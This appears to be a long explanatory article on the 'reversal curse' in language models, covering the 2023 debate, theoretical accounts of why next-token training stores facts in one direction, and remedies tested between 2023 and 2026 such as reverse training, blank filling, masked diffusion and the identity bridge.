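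At least one apparent case also came from ordinary use rather than from questions designed to expose a flaw. A commenter had once asked ChatGPT for what work the physicist Ed Witten won a Fields Medal in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten. A single anecdote does not show that such errors are common.

The authors mostly agreed with Gwern about how much the curse affected the models of 2023 in practice. One of them wrote that it did not seem to be a strong impediment, since nobody had noticed it earlier, and that training data present many facts in both directions. *One Man's Modus Ponens* itself warns that a contradiction between two claims does not show which one is wrong, and that deciding between them takes evidence from outside the argument. Here, that would have been a measurement of how much performance improves when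 a model can reverse facts, which nobody in the discussion had in September 2023.

### The comparison with people

The critics' first premise is persuasive largely because of the belief that people reverse facts effortlessly. Psychologists have long found that most people have more trouble recalling a list backward than forward, but they usually test this with short lists of digits or words that the person has just heard or seen. The closest counterpart in a language model is text in the context, where models had little trouble with reversal. The alphabet is a better comparison because people keep it in long-term memory, and they also find it harder in reverse.

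One author suggested, calling the idea highly speculative, that people do learn in one direction. We can count down easily but can't recite a poem backwards, because we have practised only the first. When a person learns a fact that works in both directions, the author thought, a little repetition supplies the missing order. Someone learning Spanish might silently repeat "casa, house, casa, house", which contains both orders. On this account, people avoid most of the curse by rehearsing, and their underlying memory may be no more symmetrical than a model's.

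A common objection to training a model on reversed text was that it would avoid the problem without solving it, since the model still would not infer one order from the other. One commenter answered that nobody knows how people learn, and that the brain may be doing something equivalent to reversing its own input, in which case the objection would be weaker.

The celebrity questions are harder to compare. One commenter predicted that people would show the same gap as GPT-4, because they file the information under the celebrity, not the parent. Another compared the task to a search. "Tom Cruise" leads straight to the most famous person of that name, but no Mary Lee Pfeiffer is famous enough to be an obvious starting point, so a person would have to check the children of everyone with that name until they found a film star.

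A third commenter expected people to show the reverse of GPT-4's pattern. People recognize many names they could not recall, so more of them might name Cruise when given Pfeiffer than name Pfeiffer when given Cruise. Similarly, "Who was born in Ulm?" might be easier than "Where was Einstein born?" This commenter thought a fair test would need pairs in which both names are equally familiar. Someone else proposed asking each question of a separate group of people, because each question gives away the answer to the other. The authors offered to include the results in a later version of the paper, but nobody in the discussion reported any.

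Another participant claimed that children under about seven do not automatically infer "B is A" either. The evidence they gave was about whether a child understands that the number of objects in a row stays the same when someone spreads them out, which is a different ability.

People probably have some version of the reversal curse, though Berglund and colleagues knew of none as stark as GPT-3's. A person who had thoroughly learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* might not recall his name from the title alone, but would very likely pick it out of a list of thirty. GPT-3's probabilities showed no trace of the fact. The comparison with Cruise's mother misses this difference because a wrong answer about her does not show whether any association is present.

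Marcus rejected the comparison. He wrote in a footnote that he would not want a calculator to be slower and less accurate at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100.000 × 13 just because a person would be. He thought computers should make the best possible use of the information they have, whatever people's limits are. That is a reasonable standard for judging a product, but it does not support his claim about AGI, because no person meets it. If people also store facts in one direction, then one-way storage alone can't keep a machine from reaching their level.

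### What each view implied for later models

Marcus's position implied that larger models of the same design would keep failing until developers added a new mechanism, but he set no date or test for this. His most testable expectation was that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would have trouble with the invented facts from the first experiment. He described Bing as supplementing a language model with some neurosymbolic methods, which he thought helped with known facts. A failure on the invented facts would have been weak evidence for his larger claim, because a search cannot find a fact that exists only in a fine-tuning set.

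Leo expected the weakness to be gone by the time AGI arrived but did not say when that would be. Patel's estimate includes a date but does not depend on whether models can reverse facts.

Gwern also made a forecast that later work could check. He wrote that he would be surprised if any fix for reversal brought large gains on benchmarks not designed to require it, except perhaps trivia questions. He thought the critics could still be right if models had so far improved by learning to answer easier questions. Once those ran out, the missing ability would hold the models back and the scaling curves would flatten. He found this more plausible than the other replies he considered, but still unlikely, and suggested testing it by training models of various sizes on data that included reversed text.

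Berglund and colleagues made the most specific forecast, though about an existing model. They expected GPT-4 to fail reliably on less famous celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', such as the actor Gabriel Macht. They also thought that including the invented facts in a model's original training would give much the same result as fine-tuning. The commenter who had predicted otherwise limited the prediction to models at least as strong as GPT-3, so results from the small models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch could not settle the question.

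The same commenter had gotten GPT-4 to name Cruise by telling it to list celebrities and their mothers, and expected that a more capable model could learn to do this without the hint. That prediction could come true without any change in how the weights store facts.

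## 2023 to 2026: why a fact is stored in one direction

In 2023, most people discussing the reversal curse inferred from models' answers that the problem was in how models store facts. A stronger explanation starts from how training changes the weights.

### What the training objective rewards

A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions for the individual tokens:

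p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

Take the sentence "Hawthorne composed Melodies" and treat each word as one token. The product is

p(Hawthorne) × p(composed | Hawthorne) × p(Melodies | Hawthorne composed).

Training on the sentence raises all three factors. Raising the third stores the fact. Raising the first makes the name slightly more likely in general, as Grosse and colleagues found for Zorald Pfaff. A reversed question depends on the probability of "Hawthorne" after a mention of the symphony, which is not one of the three factors.

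*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that the next-token loss does not distinguish a text from the same text reversed. The one-way effect must therefore come from the order of the words in each training sentence. This fits the results for GPT-3, which failed on reversed questions whether the name or the description had come first in training.

If the training text always puts Hawthorne's name before the title, a model can fit that text perfectly and still give the name no extra probability after the title. Bayes' rule can't be used to work out the reverse direction, because it would give the probability that the name came *before* the title, and the question requires the probability that it comes *after*.

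Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this account directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They used training methods that hide part of a sentence and have the model fill it in, so "A is B" can also train the model to produce A from B. On three sets of facts, models trained this way answered between 16.7% and 100% of reversed questions correctly. When the researchers kept everything else the same but never hid A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets, even though the models had seen many other facts in both orders.

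A rival explanation is that models do not understand how relations such as "father of" and "son of" correspond. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of name order by training small models from scratch on invented families. For 2,000 families the text gave both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", and for 500 others it gave only one of the two. If a model has seen only "A is the father of B", answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in the order used in training. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation but reverses the names. In their best runs, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that kept the order and about 50% of those that reversed it.

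Friendship showed a similar gap, although "A is a friend of B" can be reversed without changing the word for the relation. The order of the names therefore explains the gap better than a failure to understand the relation does. The 50% is well above the near-zero scores in other experiments, perhaps because each paragraph also gave people's jobs in shuffled sentences, so one person's name could appear again after the other's. The study used text built from templates and did not test whether the gap has the same cause in models already trained on ordinary text.

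### A toy example

A very small model makes the mechanism visible. It has four entities, a, b, c and d, and it reads one entity and predicts the next. Its weights are a table W of sixteen scores, with a row for each entity it can read and a column for each it can produce. The probability of y after x is

P(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σ exp(W[x, z]), with the sum over all four entities z.

All the scores start at zero, so every probability is 0.25. Now train the model on "a then b". The loss is −log P(b | a), and its slope with respect to a score in row a is P(y | a), minus 1 if y is b. That gives −0.75 for b and 0.25 for each of the others. One gradient step of size 1 subtracts these slopes from the scores:

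| Entity read | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c | Score for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of b after a is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48. The probability of a after b is still 0.25, because the model computes it from row b, and the step changed only row a. After ten steps, the forward probability is about 0.92 and the reverse is still exactly 0.25.

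The remedies that Berglund and colleagues tried in 2023 would fail here too. Repeating the sentence changes only row a. Adding examples of another pair in both directions, "c then d" and "d then c", changes only rows c and d. A bigger table has more rows, but training on "a then b" still does not change row b.

### Why shared weights do not carry the change across

The failure is unavoidable in the toy model because every ordered pair has its own weight. In a real network, each entity has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the same weights process every entity's vector. Changing the weights for one prediction therefore changes other predictions, which could in principle include the reversed fact.

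It is easy to design a model that learns both directions of a fact from one. The model could score y after x by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results. The dot product is the same in either order, so training on "a then b" also raises the score of "b then a", but such a model would reverse everything. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar objection to a symmetric loss function, which could lead a model trained on "John is tall" to produce "tall is John".

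They studied a model with a matrix Θ between the two vectors, which lets the two directions differ:

score of y after x = xᵀΘy.

A training step on "x then y" adds a multiple of xyᵀ to Θ, apart from small corrections for the other words. This changes the forward score in proportion to (x·x)(y·y), which is 1 for vectors of length one. It changes the reverse score in proportion to (x·y)², which is tiny because random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 1,000 dimensions, it averages about one thousandth. The training step therefore barely changes the reverse score, even though both scores use the same weights.

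Trained vectors are not random, and a network could learn to store related entities in a way that links them. Berglund and colleagues sketched why training doesn't encourage this. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it contains information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help if the model later had to predict A from B, but the update, which they called "myopic", depends only on how well the model currently predicts B from A. Their argument is about single updates, and they allowed that a model might still learn to store both entities symmetrically.

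Neel Nanda described the likely mechanism in September 2023. To complete "Tom Cruise's mother is", a model must first recognize the name. Early attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, copy "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". A neuron in a later layer responds when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one was "Tom", and it raises the score for "Mary". Other heads then bring up "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" at the positions that follow. The model recognizes a name through the weights leading into a neuron and produces one through the weights leading out of it. To answer the reversed question, it needs a neuron that recognizes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and raises the score for "Tom", which training on the forward fact does not help create.

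Nanda added that the model has no variable here that could stand for any person, since each direction in its internal vectors has a fixed meaning. This is close to Marcus's old complaint about neural networks. The limit does not apply to names in the prompt, which attention can copy. Nanda regarded the curse as a result of models working as intended and could not think of a fix. His account was an intuition about how transformers compute, but earlier research supports parts of it. Berglund and colleagues cited studies that describe the feed-forward layers of transformers as storing facts in directed key-value pairs. They also cited a method for editing a single fact in a model's weights, but its edits did not carry over to the reversed fact.

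*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer model that learns by filling in blanks. Training it to fill the blank in "[blank] is B" with A strengthens a weight from B to A. That weight does not depend on where B stands in the sentence, so the model can also use it to complete "B is [blank]". Sharing the weight helps here because it connects the two positions of the blank, though it does not connect the weight from B to A with the weight from A to B. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" has no such weight to share, because it never has to produce A from B during training.

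### Proofs for one-layer models

Zhu, Huang and colleagues turned the argument about near-perpendicular vectors into a theorem. Their training set contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the missing order, then at every time t

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training could cut the loss to a thousandth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of what it was. The result holds with high probability for random vectors that stay fixed during training. It also covers some models that start from earlier training, as long as they have no strong expectations about the new pairs.

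They proved a second result for a one-layer transformer that reads sentences of three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training set. For reversals missing from the training set, it never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than a uniform guess. The proof assumes, among other things, that the relevant weights start at zero and that each entity is a single token.

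To see whether the pattern holds in deeper networks, Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one. Over ten runs, the average probability of the missing reversals stayed flat or fell. When they gave the model a single entity, the correct partner's score stood out in every direction that had appeared in training, but the scores in the missing directions were close to zero.

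A factored weight matrix is harder to analyze, because the network stores it as a product of two smaller matrices and a change to either one affects many entries at once. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, treated this case. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns a one-layer transformer trained on N pairs, such as wives and their husbands, in one direction only. The theorem assumes that

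- attention stays fixed and gives equal weight to the entity and the relation;
- each entity has its own separate coordinate, so no two entities overlap;
- the vector for the reverse relation ("wife") is the exact negative of the vector for the forward one ("husband");
- the product of the two matrices can take any form, and the optimization problem below has a single solution.

The third assumption favors the model because it builds in the knowledge that the relations are opposites. Ma and colleagues meant it as an idealization of what a model might learn from ordinary text.

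The proof relies on a known result about where gradient descent ends up. Many matrices would give every training question the right answer by a fixed margin. Up to an overall scale, training approaches the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and roughly measures how much independent structure it contains. For two couples, Alice and Bob and Carol and Dan, the formulas in the proof give this matrix:

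| Possible answer | Input Alice | Input Carol | Input Bob | Input Dan | Input "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Dan | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The model adds the person's column to the relation's column. When asked for Alice's husband, it gives Bob 0.75 and everyone else −0.25. When asked for Bob's wife, it reverses the signs in the last column and adds the result to Bob's column, which is all zeros. Alice and Carol both get 0.17 and the two men get −0.17, so the model ranks the wives above the men but has no information about which wife is Bob's.

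The four zeros at the upper right, where the husbands are the input and the wives are the possible answers, are the empty block in the theorem. The model would have to store the reverse facts, which give each husband's wife, in that block. None of the training questions requires nonzero entries there, and training converges to a matrix that has none. The tie between Alice and Carol also resembles the result for GPT-3, which assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

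The empty block reflects the solution that gradient descent is biased toward for a particular training set. It does not show that a one-layer transformer is unable to represent the reversed facts. Ma and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, the block fills up if the training data include statements such as "the name of Alice is Alice", a remedy they call the identity bridge.

All these theorems are about models with at most one layer, and nobody has proved the same for a network like GPT-3. Zhu, Huang and colleagues used the same method to show that a one-layer model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" cannot go directly from A to C, though it can if it writes out B first. Yet the fine-tuned model that answered in German had combined facts from two separate documents. Large models can therefore sometimes do what the one-layer theory rules out, so the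 claim that they fail at reversal depends on experiments. The proofs show how such a failure can arise even when a model has learned the forward fact perfectly.

### Separate entries in models that can reverse

A model that learns to answer in both directions might merge the two into a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this in the models they had trained by hiding words. They recorded the network's internal activity just before it answered, and compared the activity for a fact with the activity for its reversal and for other facts. In both types of model, the activity for a fact and its reversal remained far apart.

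They also tested whether a model's activity changes in the same way between any fact and its reversal. They subtracted the activity for the reversal from the activity for the fact, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In left-to-right models, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions at once, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. The researchers concluded that the models had probably learned the reversed fact separately. They noted that their classifier could detect only linear patterns.

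*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports a structure that such a classifier could miss. Its experiments used small models trained on family relations, only some of which could reverse facts. Adding a constant vector to get from one entity to the other worked only for husband and wife. A bilinear test, which links two entities' vectors through a matrix, as in xᵀΘy, succeeded for every relation in the models that could reverse facts and almost never in the others. This is a correlation, so the structure may result from learning to reverse facts rather than cause it. Still, it suggests that some networks link the two directions of a fact more closely than they would if they stored them as unrelated entries.

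### Storage and recall

One-way storage would explain why a model cannot produce a name from a description, but it leaves open whether the model can use the fact in some other way. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities from the 2023 study. They then asked each question in two forms, an open one and a multiple-choice one with four options. The table gives the range of scores over the six models:

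| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name, then description | Description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description, then name | Name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description, then name | Description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

The scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the response. The multiple-choice scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

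Models show the reversal curse on the open questions. In the second row, models that almost never produced the name still picked it from four options about 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that the models have learned the connection between name and description, and that the curse is mainly a weakness in recalling facts backwards.

One-way storage would also produce this result. The answer options supply the names, as the list of celebrities did in the questions about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so the model can retrieve each person's description in the trained direction. The experiment therefore does not show that the weights hold the reversed fact.

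The models in the last row had learned to go from description to name and did so reliably when asked an open question. When given the same description and four names to choose from, they did no better than guessing, even though the fact was in their weights and the question gave the description first, as in training.

Lin and colleagues attributed this to the models' tendency to begin recall from names. They asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The fact had a name as its subject in at least 70% of cases, and usually far more. After training on a sentence that gave Uriah Hawthorne's name last, one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him. Starting from a name doesn't help if the model has only learned to get from the description to the name. Unmodified chat models did the same with real celebrities, beginning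 with the name more than 90% of the time. A measure of each word's effect on the choice also suggested that names mattered more than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

How often a name and a description appeared together does not by itself explain the models' choices, because the two appeared together just as often in the description-first facts, where the models scored at chance. Training for twenty passes over the data instead of three did not change those scores. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they did not test the leading closed models of the time or establish where the tendency comes from.

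So a model may fail to use a correct entry in its weights, and it can sometimes answer correctly without one. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports a test without answer options, again on data from the 2023 study. Ordinary fine-tuned models failed to reverse the facts even with many attempts at each question, which is evidence against a weak reverse association that would surface with more tries. Models trained to reason before answering recovered some of the reversed facts, though fewer than models that had the facts in the prompt. A reasoning model may supply the names itself, as GPT-4 did when a reader asked it to list celebrities and their mothers.

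## 2023 to 2026: attempts to remove the reversal curse

If the reversal curse comes from a one-way training signal, an obvious remedy is to also train the model to predict the earlier name from the later one. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers did this by changing the training objective, the training text or the network itself. Two more ambitious proposals, published in 2026, aimed for a model that can reverse a fact without any training in predicting the earlier name from the later one.

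### Filling in blanks

The GLM language models learned by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Training removes a stretch of text, and the model rebuilds it token by token from the text on both sides. If the missing stretch is the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time", the model has to produce her name from the description, as a reversed question would require.

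Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested whether this explains why some models suffer from the curse. They fine-tuned GLM and Llama on the invented name-first facts from the 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues. They also wrote a fine-tuning method called BICO, which gives Llama an objective similar to GLM's. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers:

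| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Forward questions | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion | Blank filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Blank filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
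| Llama, 13 billion | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The GLM rows are the cleanest evidence because each pair starts from the same weights and uses the same facts. They also show that GLM could not reverse any of the new facts it learned by next-token prediction, despite its earlier training in filling blanks.

Llama needed some adaptation because it was trained to use only earlier tokens, so its position encoding had only represented distances backward. BICO therefore treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places back. During fine-tuning, it replaces 15% of the tokens with a filler token and trains the model to restore them. Half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction, because without them the model became worse at finishing a text. After fine-tuning, the model runs from left to right as usual.

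BICO hardly helped with facts that gave the description before the name. It raised the probability of the right description, but seldom enough for the model to produce it. Lv and colleagues suspected that models have learned from ordinary text that one person fits many descriptions, so a name does not strongly predict any one of them.

The gains were also small outside the invented facts. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama solved 5.3% of reversed problems, which state the result and ask for one of the original numbers. With BICO it solved 6.5%. Llama was also trained to translate 100 phrases from Chinese to English, then tested on translating them from English to Chinese. It got 69 right with BICO and 63 with ordinary training, up from 51 with no training.

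### Training on reversed text

A second approach changes the training text but not the objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse order. They compared several ways of reversing a sentence. Reversing every word turns "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" into "Melodies Abyssal of composer the is Hawthorne Uriah". If a program first finds the names and keeps each one intact, the result is "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". Another version, which takes less computation, cuts the text at random into segments and reverses their order.

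The model still predicts from left to right, but on the reversed text it has to produce the composer after the title. Golovneva and colleagues compared the reversed text to a second language. Word order distinguishes it from ordinary English, so training on it should not make the model worse at ordinary English. What the model learns from either kind of text should carry over to the other, as happens with models trained on several human languages.

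"Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse" first tested training on both original and reversed text using made-up code names. The training data contained every fact in one order and half of the facts in the other order as well. Standard training scored 0% on the missing half. Reversing the order of all the words worked for two-word names (95.8%) but not for five-word names (2.0%), probably because the model had learned the longer names only backward. Reversing the text but keeping the words within each name in their original order gave 100% at every name length. Splitting the text into random segments and reversing the order of the segments did equally well if the segments could be at least as long as the names.

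The method also worked when a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters learned Berglund and colleagues' kind of invented facts in fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning text | Reversed questions, name-first facts | Reversed questions, description-first facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original order only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Plus reversed text, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Plus reversed text, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

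The program that keeps names intact breaks up descriptions because they are not names. Random segments of up to 25 tokens often keep a whole description together, which would explain why only random segments helped in the last column.

Golovneva and colleagues tested reversal on the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had used in 2023. When the reversal kept names intact, the model could give a person's full name 99.0% of the time from all six attributes, but never from the birth date alone. The name comes at or near the end of each reversed biography, and the researchers concluded that the model ties it to all the preceding attributes jointly. This remains a weakness because a question often contains only one clue.

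Golovneva and colleagues also used reversed text in the original training of models with 1.4 billion parameters. One model read 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Another read half as much text in both directions, which took the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave each model the names of celebrities' parents and asked for the child. In ten attempts per question, the model trained on reversed text found the celebrity 10.4% of the time and the ordinary model 3.9%. Reversed text clearly helped, but the model still failed on most questions. Both models were small and knew little about celebrities in either direction.

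This experiment also tests Gwern's forecast that fixing the reversal curse would bring no large gains on benchmarks that do not require reversal. Across nine standard benchmarks, the best model trained with reversed text averaged 48.8%. A model trained on the same text only forward averaged 47.5%, and the one trained on twice as much ordinary text averaged 49.4%. The forecast held, but the test was weak because the remedy worked only partly and the experiment covered a single model size. The figures also imply that training on fresh text works better when a developer has plenty of it, but that a developer who has run out may gain from training on the old text in reverse.

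### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order rather than from left to right. During training, a random share of the tokens in each text is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on either side. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion, are two open models of this type.

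Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one order. On T-REx, a set of general facts, LLaDA answered 81.5% of reversed questions correctly and Dream 35.0%. None of the left-to-right models exceeded 2.8%, and Qwen-3.5, the most recent of them, scored 0.0% even though it had learned every fact perfectly in the forward order. On questions about parents and children, the diffusion models scored between 44% and 54%, and the left-to-right models between 0.5% and 16%. Dream's developers had started from a left-to-right model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA on T-REx.

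Jeon and colleagues argued that the training objective alone cannot explain the diffusion models' advantage, because it covers only blanks that come before B. To answer "B is [blank]", the model also has to reuse the weight from B to A, which requires the blank to attend to B even when B comes before it.

In their one-layer model, the score that B adds to A as the content of a blank is a product of two numbers,

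contribution = α × Y(A, B),

where Y(A, B) is the weight that stores the link from B to A, and α is how much attention the blank pays to B. In most modern transformers, position affects only α.

How much α changes when the blank moves to the other side of B depends on how the model encodes position. ALiBi only adds a term for distance to each attention score, so the scores in the two arrangements are perfectly correlated. RoPE, the method used in LLaDA and Dream, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on distance. Under an idealized assumption about the vectors, Jeon and colleagues proved a lower limit on the average correlation between the two scores. This limit is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens and typical vector sizes. An older method adds a position vector to the token itself, which makes the stored link depend on position.

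The theory therefore predicts an order, with ALiBi first, RoPE second and the older method last. One-layer models trained on sequences of ten tokens in a single order confirmed it:

| Encoding of position | Forward questions | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the token | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The order was the same for sequences of twenty tokens, and a left-to-right model with one layer scored 0% on the reversed questions. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed only the factor identified in the theory. In LLaDA they could only observe signs that accompany the mechanism. Attention scores in the two arrangements were correlated, and the probability of the reversed answer rose during training on the forward facts.

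LLaDA still falls well short of its forward accuracy. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, argued from this gap that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", and then on the question "A's parent is whom?" with B as the answer. They tested four wordings, both on this model and on one trained with their own remedy:

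| Question | Answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% | 49.8% |

The second row weakens their conclusion. "Whose child is A?" names A and has B as its answer, as in training, but the model did no better on it than on the reversed questions. Much of the drop must therefore come from the unfamiliar wording, not the direction. The second stage of training may also have contributed to the drop, because it hid only the answers, so the model never had to predict A.

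DiffER hides whole names instead of parts of them, adds both orders for 200 of the pairs, and adds 200 exercises in naming the inverse relation. He et al. had attributed about 27% of errors to names the model pieced together wrongly. DiffER raised scores on the three unfamiliar wordings by only one to four percentage points.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues' identity bridge leaves the left-to-right model and its objective unchanged and only adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. An example with a single couple shows why these sentences fill the block that is empty in Theorem 3.3.

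Leave out the relations, and suppose that training requires a score of 1 for Bob when the input is Alice. The two identity sentences require a score of 1 for each person given their own name. The score for Alice when the input is Bob, which would hold the reversed fact, is free, and x stands for it:

| Possible answer | Input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this matrix, which gradient descent tends to keep small, is

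√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|),

which is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Without the identity sentences, the two scores on the diagonal can stay at 0. The norm is then 1 + |x|, and the minimum is at x = 0. The same bias that leaves the reversed fact out in one case puts it in when the identity sentences are present.

In a real language model the plain version failed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, and "The name of Alice is Alice" did not teach it to reverse a single one. They then reworded the data into three kinds of sentence:

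- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times;
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice";
- "The name of Bob is Bob".

The model can treat "Alice's husband" as a person whose name is Bob and whose wife is Alice. Since "Bob" also has the name Bob, the model may generalize that his wife is Alice too. In the same way, a model that learns that one resident of Japan speaks Japanese can extend this to another resident. With this wording, the model correctly answered about 50% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with about 0% after training on the forward facts alone. A test with parents and children gave nearly the same result.

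The missing half is partly due to a shortcut. A model can complete "The wife of Alice's husband is" by copying the name that follows "the wife of", and the same shortcut makes it answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learned this shortcut within a few training steps, long before it could reverse anything.

Success also depended heavily on the length of the names. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token first names, and 10% for three-token names. Most full names have at least three tokens. The result was also sensitive to weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Accuracy was 12% at a value of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The identity bridge shows that an ordinary left-to-right model can reverse facts it has seen in only one direction, which many researchers had thought impossible, but these limits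 make it less valuable as a method.

### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, looked for the cause in how transformers represent entities. The binding problem, an old question in neuroscience and cognitive science, is how a mind keeps the features and roles of one thing together. In "A is B", the model reads A and produces B, and in "B is A" the roles are swapped. Wang and Sun conjectured that the model represents an entity inconsistently in the two roles, so what it learns about B as an answer doesn't help when B appears in a question. They also conjectured that representations of different entities are entangled, so learning about one disturbs another.

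The first conjecture fits Neel Nanda's account, in which a model uses different weights to recognize a name and to produce it. It would also explain why long names are harder to reverse, which Wang and Sun observed, as did Ma and colleagues. A name of several tokens has no single vector that could be used both to recognize it and to produce it.

Wang and Sun's remedy is a model based on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the internal representation of the missing part, whereas a language model predicts tokens. What the model predicts is then the same kind of thing as what it reads, which removes the difference between the roles. They report that this design reverses facts without reversed data and without letting the model look ahead. Adding memory layers that keep the representations of different entities apart improved it further. The models could also combine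 facts stored in their weights to solve large arithmetic problems, and did better on them than leading language models.

This last result is unusual among the remedies because it suggests that the ability to reverse facts is useful for something else. However, it comes from a specialized design tested on purpose-built problems, and a general language model of this type would still have to match transformers at everything they already do well.

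### Whether the remedies solve the problem

The table compares the remedies. The percentages come from different tests, so they are more useful for judging whether each remedy works than for ranking the remedies.

| Remedy | What changes | Models tested | Reversed questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank filling (Lv and colleagues) | Objective and attention | GLM, 2 and 10 billion parameters | 88% and 74%, from 0% |
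| BICO (Lv and colleagues) | Objective and attention, in fine-tuning only | Llama, 7 and 13 billion | 68% and 72%, from 0% |
| Reverse training (Golovneva and colleagues) | Data | Llama-2, 7 billion | 99% for name-first facts, from 0%; 70% for description-first, from 4% |
| Masked diffusion (Jeon and colleagues; He and colleagues) | Objective and attention | LLaDA, 8 billion; Dream, 7 billion | 25% to 82%, depending on model and wording |
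| Identity bridge (Ma and colleagues) | Data | Llama-3.2, 1 billion | About 50%, from about 0% |
| Predicting representations (Wang and Sun) | Objective and architecture | A new design based on JEPA | Reverses facts without reversed data |

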